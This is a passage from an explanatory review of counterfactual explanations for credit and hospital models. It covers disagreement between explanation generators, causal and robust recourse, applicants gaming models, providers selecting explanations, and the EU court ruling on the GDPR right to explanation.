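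The averages over all 40 datasets were as follows.

| | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion, ten counterfactual generators | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Exclusion, with SHAP and Anchors added | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Span, ten counterfactual generators | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Span, with SHAP and Anchors added | 73.9% | 72.8% |

An exclusion of 99.6% is almost inevitable when explanations are short, because a feature can be excluded unless it appears in every explanation. In the census example, NICE (prox) changes one feature, so that one explanation is enough to make the other 13 avoidable. If ten generators each picked 40% of the features at random, a given feature would appear in all ten explanations about once in 10,000 cases, and the exclusion would be 99.99%. The measure is still a fair warning about what a bank could hide, but it is very weak evidence that the generators contradict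 one another.

The span is more informative, though part of it also follows automatically from how some generators work. NICE (none) and WIT return real training cases, and two cases hardly ever have exactly the same value on a finely measured numerical scale, so these generators change nearly every numerical feature. The results for individual datasets fit this explanation. For the random forest, the span was above 90% on nine of the ten datasets that contain only numerical features, and on none of the other 30. The tenth numerical dataset, Spambase, had a span of 36%. It records how often certain words occur in emails, and most words are absent from most emails, so two emails often share a value of zero.

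GeCo changed 74% of the features on average, but the average span for all ten generators together was only 62% or 63%. The span can't be lower than GeCo's share if both averages cover the same cases. The most likely explanation is that GeCo often found no counterfactual, which lowered the average span. If so, the span would be higher for cases in which every generator succeeds.

### DiCE against NICE

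The pairwise figures come closest to what an applicant would notice. The table shows the average feature disagreement for DiCE and some versions of NICE.

| Changed by | But not by | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | NICE (prox) | 55.3% | 65.7% |
| NICE (prox) | DiCE | 54.2% | 58.6% |
| DiCE | NICE (spars) | 59.4% | 67.5% |
| NICE (spars) | DiCE | 53.5% | 59.0% |
| NICE (prox) | NICE (spars) | 17.2% | 10.7% |
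| NICE (spars) | NICE (prox) | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| NICE (none) | NICE (prox) | 47.2% | 54.3% |
| NICE (prox) | NICE (none) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DiCE and NICE (prox) both aim to stay close to the original input, but on average each leaves unchanged more than half of the features that the other changes. For the random forest, only about a quarter of the features changed by either method were changed by both. A bank that switched from one package to the other would often give its applicants different advice, even if its model stayed the same.

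The versions of NICE agree far more because they copy from the same training case. This also explains the zeros in the last row. NICE (none) copies every feature value that differs between that case and the input, so NICE (prox) can't change a feature that NICE (none) leaves alone. Their agreement doesn't mean that those features matter most to the model, since another training case at the same distance might have led all of them to change different features.

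Disagreement also depends on how many features each generator changes. For the random forest, DiCE changed 40% of the features and NICE (prox) changed 19%. If they chose features independently, NICE (prox) would miss 81% of the features DiCE changed, on average. The measured figure was 55%, so the two generators tend towards the same features, but not reliably enough for an applicant to count on it.

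### What drives the differences

Brughmans and colleagues conclude that the size of the disagreement depends mainly on the dataset and the type of generator, and hardly on the model. Across datasets, the span of the ten generators ranged from about 20% to 100%. For the random forest, the six generators designed to produce plausible counterfactuals had a joint span of 57.5%, compared with 37.4% for the four designed only to keep changes small or few (DiCE, SEDC, NICE (prox) and NICE (spars)). The researchers attribute this gap to plausible counterfactuals changing more features. The difference in group size probably also contributes, because adding a generator can never reduce a span.

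Switching from the random forest to the neural network barely changed the span of any dataset, and the correlation between the two was above 99%. This doesn't show that the same features appeared for both models, because the span is only the number of features that appear. For example, the span would be the same if the explanations involved income and debt for the random forest but savings and age for the neural network.

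Two of the 40 datasets, "Diabetes" and "Pima", are almost certainly the same data under two names, since each has 768 cases, eight numerical features and the same balance of outcomes. Several others also look like duplicates, so I would trust the overall pattern in the results more than the exact averages.

### Three generators on the same predictions

In a newer comparison, Ignatiev and colleagues ran the three generators described in earlier sections (DiCE, Growing Spheres and the method of Wachter and colleagues) on the 3,755 predictions they had used to count ties. They did this once for the XGBoost tree ensembles and once for small neural networks trained on the same 21 datasets, which had 27 features on average.

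| | DiCE | Growing Spheres | Wachter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features changed, XGBoost (mean) | 2.3 | 3.5 | 20.6 |
| Features changed, neural networks (mean) | 2.1 | 9.8 | 20.1 |
| Cases with a valid result, XGBoost | 99.97% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Cases with a valid result, neural networks | 100% | 98.3% | 89.4% |

For the same case and model, one generator typically returns two changes and another returns a long list. Ignatiev and colleagues warn against using the figures as a general ranking, because the methods are designed for different goals. The method of Wachter and colleagues, for example, minimises the total size of the changes, not their number.

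That can't be the whole explanation, because minimising an L1 distance usually leaves most features unchanged. Implementation details probably matter more. The program started each search from a real case that already had the desired decision, and such a case would normally differ from the input in most features. It aimed for a probability of 1, far beyond the boundary. Unlike DiCE and Growing Spheres, it had no final step to undo small changes. A search that stops slightly short of the optimum may leave a tiny difference in every feature, and the count includes even tiny differences.

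The settings of DiCE and Growing Spheres matter as well. DiCE used random search, which ignores the proximity and diversity weights. Growing Spheres drew 2,000 points per shell from a starting radius of 0.1, whereas the 2017 experiments used 10,000 points and a radius of 0.001. For datasets with more than two classes, Ignatiev and colleagues ran DiCE once for each alternative class and kept the result with the fewest changes, which gave several chances to find a counterfactual with few changes. They ran Growing Spheres only once and accepted any other class.

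The averages don't hold for every dataset. With XGBoost, Growing Spheres changed fewer features than DiCE on 5 of the 21 datasets. On one of these, about divorce, it changed 3.8 features on average, compared with 5.6 for DiCE.

### Changes that nobody needs to make

Some of the differences between generators come from changes that have no effect on the decision. The clearest case is the "promoters" dataset, where the XGBoost model uses only one of the 58 features, so only a change to that feature can alter the decision. Growing Spheres always changed one feature, while on average DiCE changed 1.4 and the method of Wachter and colleagues changed 40.7.

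Ignatiev and colleagues also have a test that works for models with many features. For each counterfactual, they computed a sufficient reason for the new decision, which is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees that decision. If a changed feature is not in the set, the generator could have left that feature unchanged. For XGBoost, they found at least one such feature in 22.6% of the counterfactuals from DiCE, 0.7% of those from Growing Spheres and 99.2% of those from the method of Wachter and colleagues. For the neural networks, the shares were 9.2%, 6.1% and 82.6%, respectively.

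These are minimum figures, because a counterfactual can have several sufficient reasons, and another one might reveal more unnecessary changes. In the DiCE results for XGBoost that failed the test, an average of 43% of the changed features were unnecessary. An applicant with such a result might be told that they need more income and a longer employment history when more income alone would be enough. It is still true that the model would have approved the application with both changes, but people are likely to assume that both are necessary.

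The Growing Spheres results also cast doubt on the finding about models. With the same data, cases and settings, the average number of changed features rose from 3.5 for XGBoost to 9.8 for the neural networks. A tree's output changes only when a value crosses one of its thresholds, so many of the small random changes have no effect and the last step can undo them. A neural network's score responds at least slightly to most features, so the last step can undo fewer changes. The other two generators changed about as many features for one model as for the other. Whether the model matters therefore depends on the generator, and Brughmans and colleagues tested none that works like Growing Spheres.

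The comparison leaves out which features the three methods changed. Averages of 2.3 and 3.5 could come from two generators that nearly always change the same features, with one adding an extra, or from two that never change the same features.

### The same name on different programs

Christodoulou and Sun compared three public packages, DiCE, NICE and a method that trains a second model by reinforcement learning to propose counterfactuals. They generated about 100,000 counterfactuals for logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks, on artificial and real data. For random forests, the packages behaved very differently even with only two features. At high noise on the two-feature dataset, the median movement was 0.63 for NICE, 0.92 for the reinforcement-learning method and 1.25 for DiCE.

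No combination of model and package was the most stable on every artificial dataset. Christodoulou and Sun retrained the model at each noise level, so these figures mix the effect of a new model with the generator's randomness. Only the low-noise results for the simpler models come close to separating the two.

Results also differ between programs with the same name. DiCE flipped the decision in only 33% of 60 cases in tests by Isa and colleagues, but it almost never failed in tests by Ignatiev and colleagues. Isa and colleagues had written their own version of DiCE for a random forest. This version changes features at random, but important ones more often. Their version of Wachter and colleagues' method changed an average of 61.6 of the classifier's 62 features. It estimated the model's slope from small test steps, which works poorly on a forest because the forest's score is flat almost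 everywhere. Isa and colleagues concede that this isn't a fair picture of the method on smoother models.

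## What changes for a person who acts on the explanation

Counterfactuals that are equally correct about the model can differ greatly in how much work they require from someone who plans to follow the advice and apply again for a loan. Some of the suggested changes may not lead to a loan at all.

### Three changes that would each secure credit

*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) reproduces an example from Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019). A classifier has denied a person credit, and any one of three changes would reverse the decision.

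| Change | Present value | Required value |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer credit cards | 5 | 3 |
| Less debt | $3,250 | $1,000 |
| A savings account and a retirement account | Neither | Both |

The first two tie on the number of changed features, and the third comes last. Ranking them by effort would probably give a different order. Closing two unused cards takes a couple of phone calls, and opening two accounts might take an afternoon. Repaying $2,250 takes most of a year for someone who can spare $200 a month, but a person with $10,000 in cash could do it today. Two people with identical files could therefore rank the three changes differently.

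Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that distance between lists of feature values is the wrong measure of what a change requires of a person. One of their objections is to scaling features by their spread in the data. This might make a year in the same job equivalent to $5,000 of annual income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Neither rate reflects how hard it is for a particular applicant to earn more or stay in the same job. They would prefer a measure based on money, effort or time, but point out that the amounts required vary from person to person and that the lender usually doesn't know them.

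The other part of the argument is that people can change features only through actions, and one action often changes several features. In an example from the same paper, an applicant could get credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait.

Suppose income and length of employment trade off evenly, with $5,000 counting as much as six months, so that $2,500 and three months together would also be enough. An applicant who expects a $2,500 raise in three months then needs to do nothing else. Another applicant, after two years with the same employer, reads "$5,000 more income" and takes a new job that pays $10,000 more. The new job resets the length of employment to zero. Losing 24 months counts against the applicant as much as losing $20,000 of income, so the new job would have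 to pay $25,000 more for the model to approve the applicant on the first day. The applicant is refused again, despite earning twice the suggested increase. Barocas and colleagues warn about this kind of case, in which a short explanation omits a feature that the person needs to leave alone.

Even a person who changes the right feature can overshoot. A model might score applicants with two to four years in their job higher than those with five or more, so someone who waits too long may lose the benefit. The advice may also conflict with the person's other plans, for instance if staying in a job to get the loan means giving up better health insurance elsewhere. And the explanation may describe how to get a loan at a high interest rate when the applicant would accept only a low one.

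Generators can still use distances. If someone chose the weights to reflect how hard each change would be for the applicant, the nearest counterfactual would also be the easiest. The problem is that most generators, by default, take the weights from the training data alone.

### When one change brings about another

Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest altered input. This requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on others. For any proposed action, the method predicts the person's new feature values in three steps:

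1. From the person's present values, work out the part of each feature that the equations leave unexplained, such as saving more than is usual at that income.
2. Set the features the person acts on to their new values.
3. Recalculate the features that depend on them, keeping the unexplained parts as they were.

If feature *i* depends on other features through a function fᵢ, and the person doesn't act on it directly, then

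new xᵢ = old xᵢ + fᵢ(new causes) − fᵢ(old causes)

The search then picks the cheapest action after which the classifier would approve.

In the loan model, each unit of income adds 2 points and each unit of debt repaid adds 1. Suppose each extra unit of income leads the applicant to repay half a unit of debt. Raising income by *a* units then adds 2*a* + 0.5*a* = 2.5*a* points. The applicant is 4 points short, so raising income by 1.6 units is enough, whereas the counterfactual that changes only income raises it by 2.

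The applicant ends up with 1.6 more units of income and 0.8 fewer units of debt. With unscaled changes, the L1 distance to that point is 2.4, so a generator that minimises L1 would instead return the income change at a distance of 2. The first point is still easier to reach, because the applicant only has to raise income by 1.6 units and the debt falls as a result.

Side effects can also work against the applicant. If the better-paid job requires a car loan that adds half a unit of debt for each extra unit of income, then raising income by 2 units gains only 3 points and the bank refuses again. The applicant would need to raise income by about 2.7 units.

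Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features named in a counterfactual leads to that counterfactual, in general, only if those features don't affect any others. They also prove that, given the true causal model, the best action never takes more effort than acting out the nearest counterfactual. This second result is almost automatic, because acting out the counterfactual is one of the options the search considers.

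The paper tests the method on German credit data. A 32-year-old man wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, and the classifier labeled him a risk. In the nearest counterfactual, he was six years older. The action that took the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which according to the causal model would also shorten the repayment period by two months. By the paper's measure, this took 42% less effort than acting on the nearest counterfactual. Across 50 people, actions taken from nearest counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the least-effort actions when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

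The theorem already implies the direction of these results, so only their size is new information. That size depends on equations that the researchers estimated from the data and then treated as true, and nobody in the experiment followed the advice. The researchers also measured effort by dividing each change by the feature's range, which is open to the objection of Barocas and colleagues.

The paper distinguishes features that a person cannot change, such as race, from features that they cannot set directly but can change through other actions, such as a credit score, which changes when they pay off debts. This distinction is useful even without a full causal model. If a DiCE user excludes both features from the search, the search holds both fixed, whatever else the person does.

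### How much causal knowledge this takes

To use the method, a bank must know which features affect which others and by how much. It must also know that no unmeasured factor influences several features at once. Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is "rarely known".

Data on incomes and debts usually can't show whether a raise would reduce debt. People with higher incomes may have less debt because both go with a wealthy family, in which case a raise wouldn't repay anything. Advice based on a wrong causal model can be worse than advice based on none. Suppose the bank assumes that each added unit of income repays half a unit of debt, but the real effect is zero. An applicant who follows its advice and adds 1.6 units of income gains 3.2 points and is refused, whereas the 2 units in the ordinary counterfactual would have been enough.

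Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. They instead offer two methods that aim for a high probability of success. One averages over many equations that fit the data. The other uses the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant, and requires knowing only which features affect which. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) points out that these methods still assume no hidden common causes.

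Karimi and colleagues reply to the objection that advice taken from ordinary counterfactuals rests on causal assumptions too. It assumes either that the features don't affect one another or that the person can hold all the others still without effort. That seems right, so a bank can't avoid the problem by ignoring causes. It could instead compute the required change under several plausible assumptions and recommend the largest. If the effect of a unit of income on debt repayment is between zero and half a unit, raising income by 2 units is enough in every case. The applicant may then raise their income more than necessary, but the advice is less likely to fail.

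### When the bank retrains its model

By the time an applicant has followed the advice, the bank may be using a different model. The nearest counterfactual lies on or just past the decision boundary, so even a small shift in the boundary can turn it back into a rejection.

Suppose retraining lowers the value of a unit of income from 2 points to 1.9 and raises the value of a unit of debt repaid from 1 to 1.05, while the original application stays 4 points short. An applicant who added 2 units of income has gained 3.8 points and is refused, while one who repaid 4 units of debt has gained 4.2 and is approved. Both pieces of advice were valid when the bank gave them, and the applicants couldn't have known which would still work after retraining. With a small margin, the first applicant would have been approved, because 2.2 units of income would have gained 4.18 points.

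Because of predictive multiplicity, the decision boundary can move even if the bank retrains on the same data. Pawelczyk and colleagues studied this on two credit datasets by generating counterfactuals for one model and checking them on others of similar accuracy, some of the same type and some not. Two of their generators, Growing Spheres and an optimiser for linear models, look for small changes. The third searches the compressed codes of an autoencoder, so its results resemble real cases.

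In Pawelczyk and colleagues' results, the autoencoder's counterfactuals stayed valid on other models more often in almost every comparison, but they required larger changes. The difference in validity may come from how each method handled late payments. The people whom the model correctly approved had mostly paid on time. The optimiser often left an applicant's late payments unchanged or changed only some of them, while the autoencoder search produced records much like those of approved people. Other models are more likely to approve someone whose whole record looks good. But the autoencoder's counterfactuals were both more realistic and further from the original records, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two kept them valid.

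### Why greater distance may not help

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, studied distance directly in neural networks. For each of six datasets, they trained one network and generated counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 more networks, each without one of the training cases, and another 100 that differed only in their random seed. In the worst result, on a seizure dataset, 94% of the counterfactuals failed on the new networks. The table shows the results for Taiwanese credit data, with Euclidean distances.

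| Search | Average distance | Failed after removal of one training case | Failed with a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search within a widening radius | 0.75 | 4% | 24% |
| Minimising L1 | 1.56 | 30% | 78% |
| Minimising L2 | 2.65 | 27% | 72% |
| Minimising a mix of distances, with a term for realism | 2.82 | 29% | 53% |
| Autoencoder search of Pawelczyk and colleagues | 4.24 | 2% | 20% |

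The counterfactuals at an average distance of 2.65 failed three times as often with a new seed as those at 0.75. The search meant to minimise L2 clearly missed the nearest points, since another search found much closer ones. Across all five searches, a linear fit to distance explained 17% of the variation in failure rates on one dataset and at most 6% on each of the other five.

Moving further past a straight boundary always makes a counterfactual safer. A neural network's boundary has many pieces, and moving away from one piece can bring a point closer to another. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a network with a single hidden layer. In their experiments, the most stable counterfactuals were usually further away than the nearest ones, so some extra distance seems to be necessary, but it has to be in the right direction.

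### Five models that differ only in their seed

*Evaluating Counterfactual Robustness Across Independently Trained Predictive Models* (Emekçi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tests the same problem on tree ensembles. Emekçi trained five XGBoost models to predict whether diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using the same data and settings and changing only the seed. For each of 50 patients whom all five models had correctly flagged, DiCE generated three counterfactuals per model, 750 in total. It could change only the number of days in hospital, laboratory procedures, other procedures and medications.

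On average, a counterfactual was valid on 65% of the five models, including the one that produced it, on which it is valid by definition. On the other four, the average is about 56%, so advice based on one model had little more than an even chance of working on another. Only 26.5% were valid on all five.

Emekçi also compared which features the counterfactuals changed. The score for two counterfactuals is the number of features that both change, divided by the number that at least one changes. If one changes medications and laboratory procedures, and the other changes medications and days in hospital, the score is 1/3. The average for counterfactuals from different models was 0.51 and the median was 0.33. Two pairs of features drawn at random from the four would average 0.39.

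Some of this disagreement may come from DiCE rather than retraining, because DiCE can change different features even for the same model. The score compares only counterfactuals from different models, so it can't separate the two causes. The validity figures are easier to interpret because they come from testing the same counterfactual on each model.

When counterfactuals from different models did change the same feature, they mostly agreed on the direction. On average, 81% of the changes to a feature went in the more common direction (the lowest possible figure is 50%). Under a different model, the advice to a patient would therefore be more likely to switch to another feature than to reverse direction.

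### What it costs to make advice last

Black and colleagues propose a remedy called Stable Neighbor Search. It starts from an existing counterfactual and searches within a set radius for a point where the network gives the desired decision with high confidence and the score doesn't change steeply. Where the score is steep, small changes in the network's weights may move the boundary a long way. Measuring steepness exactly would take too much computation, so the method instead maximises the sum of the network's scores at ten points on the line from an all-zero input to the candidate.

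On the Taiwanese credit data, applying this to the L1 counterfactuals cut the failure rate with a new seed from 78% to 4%, while the average distance rose from 1.56 to 3.50. On the HELOC credit data, the failure rate fell from 43% to zero, but the distance rose about sevenfold, from 0.24 to 1.71. On the seizure data, 13% to 16% still failed with a new seed.

The theory behind the method covers only retraining of a network's last layer and gives no upper limit on the failure rate, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from these experiments. The retraining in them was very mild, with the same settings and at most one training case removed. A bank that retrains on a year of new customers changes its model more, so the failure rates could be higher.

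As the previous section showed, CROCE also requires a larger change for more protection against retraining. How much extra change is worth asking for depends on how long the applicant needs to follow the advice. Someone who needs two years has good reason to want the added protection, but it is of little use to someone who can repay a debt tomorrow and reapply the same day.

Another remedy, which Barocas and colleagues attribute to Wachter and colleagues, is for the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the bank must lend to an applicant who makes the suggested change even if its model has changed since. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, see a problem with such guarantees. If the change raised the applicant's score without making them more likely to repay, the promise commits the bank to a decision it has reason to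 think is wrong.

### A better score or a better outcome

König and colleagues distinguish *acceptance*, where the model gives the desired decision, from *improvement*, where the actual outcome that the model predicts gets better. In their example, a hospital admits visitors without a recent Covid test only if a model predicts that they aren't infected. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops, which may change the prediction but don't treat the infection, whereas vaccination reduces the risk of being infected.

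The same issue arises in Emekçi's hospital data. Ordering fewer laboratory tests may lower a patient's predicted risk of returning to hospital, but it is unlikely to make the patient healthier, because doctors tend to order more tests for people who are already ill.

König and colleagues therefore look for the cheapest action *a* that satisfies

P(Y = 1 | do(*a*), x) ≥ γ

Here Y = 1 means the real outcome is good, do(*a*) means the person takes the action, x is the person's present data, and γ is the required probability of success. Only causes of the outcome can improve it, so the search can be limited to those causes. But the causal model must now include the outcome as well as the features, so the method needs even more knowledge than Karimi and colleagues' method does.

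Advice that affects only the score can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. The model has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A rejected applicant could earn the degree, which teaches programming, or run a tool that produces GitHub activity automatically.

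Suppose 100 applicants have active GitHub profiles, 80 of them program well, and the company interviews anyone with at least a 50% chance of being a good programmer. Another 100 applicants, 10 of whom program well, are rejected and then run the tool to make their profiles active. Now only 90 of the 200 applicants with active profiles, or 45%, are good programmers. If the company retrains its model and has no other way to tell these applicants apart, it rejects all of them. The advice no longer works, and the 80 good programmers who already had active profiles lose their interviews too.

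König and colleagues prove that advice can fail in this way when it changes effects of the outcome (GitHub activity, for example, is an effect of programming skill) or when such effects influence what advice people get. They warn against both ordinary counterfactuals and the causal method of Karimi and colleagues. The causal method correctly predicts how an action changes the features, but it is still designed to change the model's decision, so it may recommend the tool. In König and colleagues' experiments, advice aimed at improvement stayed valid in a wide range of simulated settings.

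*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) simulates many rounds of this process for lending, where people might open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores. In each round, applicants take the action that raises their score most relative to the effort it takes, and the lender retrains its model on the results. As these reactions grew stronger, a model trained without accounting for them performed increasingly worse than one that did account for them. In one of the two datasets, when reactions were strong and the lender fully retrained its model each round, the model did not stabilize, so applicants would have been following advice that kept changing. The simulation assumes that the causal relations are known and that applicants respond exactly as the formula predicts.

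An applicant who was refused a loan they would have repaid needs to know what the model got wrong, rather than how to improve. König and colleagues accept this, and treat contesting a decision as a separate purpose that requires an explanation faithful to the model. They also allow that gaming a model may be justified when the model's task is morally questionable.

It is less clear whether recourse advice should have to satisfy the current model. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, required an action to improve both the prediction and the outcome. A year later they dropped the first requirement because it could rule out easier ways to improve that the model's prediction doesn't reflect. They would instead adapt the decision system so that its predictions reflect the improvement. Without that adaptation, an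 applicant could become creditworthy and still be refused.

The three changes in the credit example probably differ in how much they improve the person's ability to repay. Repaying $2,250 of debt leaves more money for the instalments on a new loan, so it probably makes repayment more likely. Closing two unused cards might help a little by removing a temptation to borrow. Opening empty savings and retirement accounts gives the model the same two entries as years of saving would, but it doesn't make the person any better able to repay. If many applicants did this, the accounts would predict repayment less well. A retrained model might then give them no weight, in which case later applicants would gain nothing by opening them.

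## Who chooses the counterfactual, and what the law asks

The bank that refuses a loan usually produces the explanation too. It picks the generator and the settings, and if there are several counterfactuals, it decides which ones the applicant sees. Its interests may differ from the applicant's. For example, an applicant who suspects discrimination wants an explanation that would reveal it, but the bank would rather not supply grounds for a complaint.

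### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) build an argument on this conflict in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They call a context cooperative when everyone involved wants the same thing, as when developers debug their own model or a company works with doctors on a skin cancer detection tool. A context is adversarial when interests are opposed, and their main example is a refused loan. Post-hoc explanations, which include counterfactuals, LIME and SHAP, are computed after a model too complex to read directly has made a decision.

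Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. There are only facts about its geometry, such as how far a feature would have to move to cross the decision boundary, and each method reports some of these facts and leaves out others. Nobody, including the applicant or a judge, can therefore show that one reasonable explanation is more correct than another, so a provider with something to hide can pick whichever suits it. They conclude that post-hoc explanations can't achieve the law's aims in adversarial contexts.

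Their evidence on counterfactuals is brief. On German Credit, which has 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Some of these may differ only in the size of a change, so there could be far fewer meaningfully different options. On breast cancer data, a linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error had none. A bank can thus determine whether a short explanation exists when it chooses its model, long before anyone asks for an explanation.

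Bordt and colleagues also consider why people trust explanations from human experts. An expert who keeps misleading people eventually loses their trust, and so has a reason to be honest. But a refused applicant may deal with the bank only once, in which case the bank lacks this incentive.

### True but selected

Bordt and colleagues say that an explanation helps someone contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true, and that nobody can assume this in an adversarial context. This worry doesn't quite fit counterfactuals, because a valid one is true of the model no matter who picked it or why. The harm has to come from what the bank leaves out.

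Suppose the loan model also deducts 4 points from anyone who lives in a certain district, and the applicant who is 4 points short lives there. The model would have approved the application with 2 more units of income, with 4 fewer units of debt, or with an address outside the district. For someone who plans to apply again, the income counterfactual is good advice, and probably better than the district one. But someone who wants to challenge the decision needs the district counterfactual, and can't learn from the income one that the district affected the score.

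The bank may have told the generator to keep the district fixed. This is an ordinary way to rule out impractical advice, so an honest bank might well do it, but it also hides the applicant's best ground for complaint. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) points out that DiCE's counterfactuals will never reveal discrimination if the user removes demographic features from the list of those that may vary. The applicant can't tell from the result why the bank chose the setting.

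The explanation is guaranteed to be true only if the bank ran the generator on the model that made the decision. To check this, someone outside the bank must be able to enter cases and see the results. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with such access no longer needs the bank's explanations, because the examiner could test the model directly, for instance by choosing a set of cases and comparing how the model treats different groups. Even access to the source code and training data wouldn't reveal a "correct" explanation, although it would expose cruder kinds of manipulation.

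This is convincing for discrimination, which is mostly a matter of patterns across many applicants. But an examiner who changes only the district and checks whether the decision flips is also computing a counterfactual. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but say the important thing is who designs them. So they object mainly to the bank making the choice. An individual applicant, who normally can't query the model, still needs the bank's explanation.

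### Motives for steering an explanation

Goethals and colleagues describe why a provider might influence an explanation and how it could do so through the training data, the model, the input or the explanation step. They concentrate on the explanation step because influencing it requires no change to the data or the model. A provider can switch methods, change settings or choose among several results, and the explanation it returns can still be technically correct.

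They illustrate the choice between explanations with a person from the Australian Credit dataset whom a model refused credit. The generator SEDC changed only whether the person had a bank account. DiCE changed only "other investments", from 0 to 24. WIT changed all 14 features. A bank that sells investments would have a reason to prefer DiCE's result.

Their paper covers several motives:

| Motive | Example |
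|---|---|
| Avoiding liability | A bank that favours one demographic group tells a refused applicant about income and doesn't mention the group |
| Promoting a belief | A body that wants stricter immigration rules reports only the language and employment factors in a model of integration |
| Keeping out unwanted applicants | One group gets small, practical suggestions, while another gets suggestions that are nearly impossible to follow |
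| Profit | A job applicant learns that knowing Python would have secured an interview, next to an advertisement for a Python course |

The third motive is a problem for the advice to ignore explanations and test the model. The model could treat both groups identically, so a test of its decisions would find nothing wrong. The unfairness would appear only when the applicants reapplied, because one group would have received much better advice. To find it, an examiner would have to compare the explanations given to the two groups.

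Goethals and colleagues also discuss a point from Barocas and colleagues about loans offered at different interest rates. A lender can choose which rate its counterfactual leads to, and may choose the most profitable one. The explanation would then be correct, but an applicant who followed it would get a more expensive loan than necessary.

The paper doesn't document a lender that has done any of this, but it shows that a lender could. So does the finding of Brughmans and colleagues that switching among ten generators made it possible to avoid 99.6% of features on average. The choice can also be arbitrary without any bad motive. Goethals and colleagues cite research in which most developers chose between conflicting explanations by rules of thumb such as personal preference. Some providers might select for good reasons, such as avoiding repeating a stereotype, though Goethals and colleagues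 doubt that an unregulated company should have the power to decide this.

### When having many explanations helps

According to both papers, having several explanations to choose from is useful when the parties' interests align. A developer looking for faults in a model benefits from seeing twenty counterfactuals, because the strangest may point to a fault. For example, one might show that the model would have approved a loan if the applicant had more debt, which the nearest counterfactual might not have shown.

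Goethals and colleagues add that the existence of multiple explanations can help even in an adversarial context, provided the person receives several of them. They cite work by Bove and colleagues (2023) on settings such as loan applications. In the district example, an applicant who saw all three counterfactuals could base plans on the first two and complain about the third.

A loan refusal is only partly adversarial. Banks earn money by lending to people who repay, so a bank gains if a refused applicant becomes creditworthy and comes back. It has much less reason to help with a complaint. It could therefore give fairly trustworthy advice on reapplying but poor evidence of any discrimination on its part. If it expects to keep the applicant as a customer for years, it also has the incentive for honesty that Bordt and colleagues find missing in a single exchange.

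### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

European and American law both give refused applicants some right to reasons. Neither specifies which of several true counterfactuals a lender must give, although both limit what the lender can leave out.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 adds safeguards, usually including the right to have a human step in and to contest the decision. A right to an explanation appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding by itself, so scholars argued for years about whether the right existed. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU's highest court would have to settle the question.

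The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the company told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which didn't match the decision, so she couldn't trust it as an explanation.

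The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. If the result sent to the woman differed from the one used to refuse her, the company also had to explain how it had reached the one it used.

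One paragraph comes very close to describing a counterfactual. In it, the Court said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says instead that giving such information "could in particular be appropriate". Counterfactuals are therefore acceptable explanations in at least some cases, much as Wachter and colleagues had hoped in 2017. But the wording doesn't require them, and it leaves open which data to vary, by how much, and how many variations to report, so "2 more units of income" and "4 fewer units of debt" both fit it.

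Other parts of the judgment count against giving only one counterfactual. The counterfactual about income shows the applicant that the bank used their income, but not that it also used their debt and district. If people must be able to understand which of their data the bank used, a single counterfactual that changes one feature seems too little. The Court also said that the main purpose of this information is to let people express their view and contest the decision. A bank that kept the district fixed to make its advice more practical would be serving a different purpose. But the judgment doesn't address this situation, and a bank could rely on the paragraph about variation to defend giving a single counterfactual.

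Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This matters for the choice among counterfactuals because an authority with the full information could find out what the company had left out.

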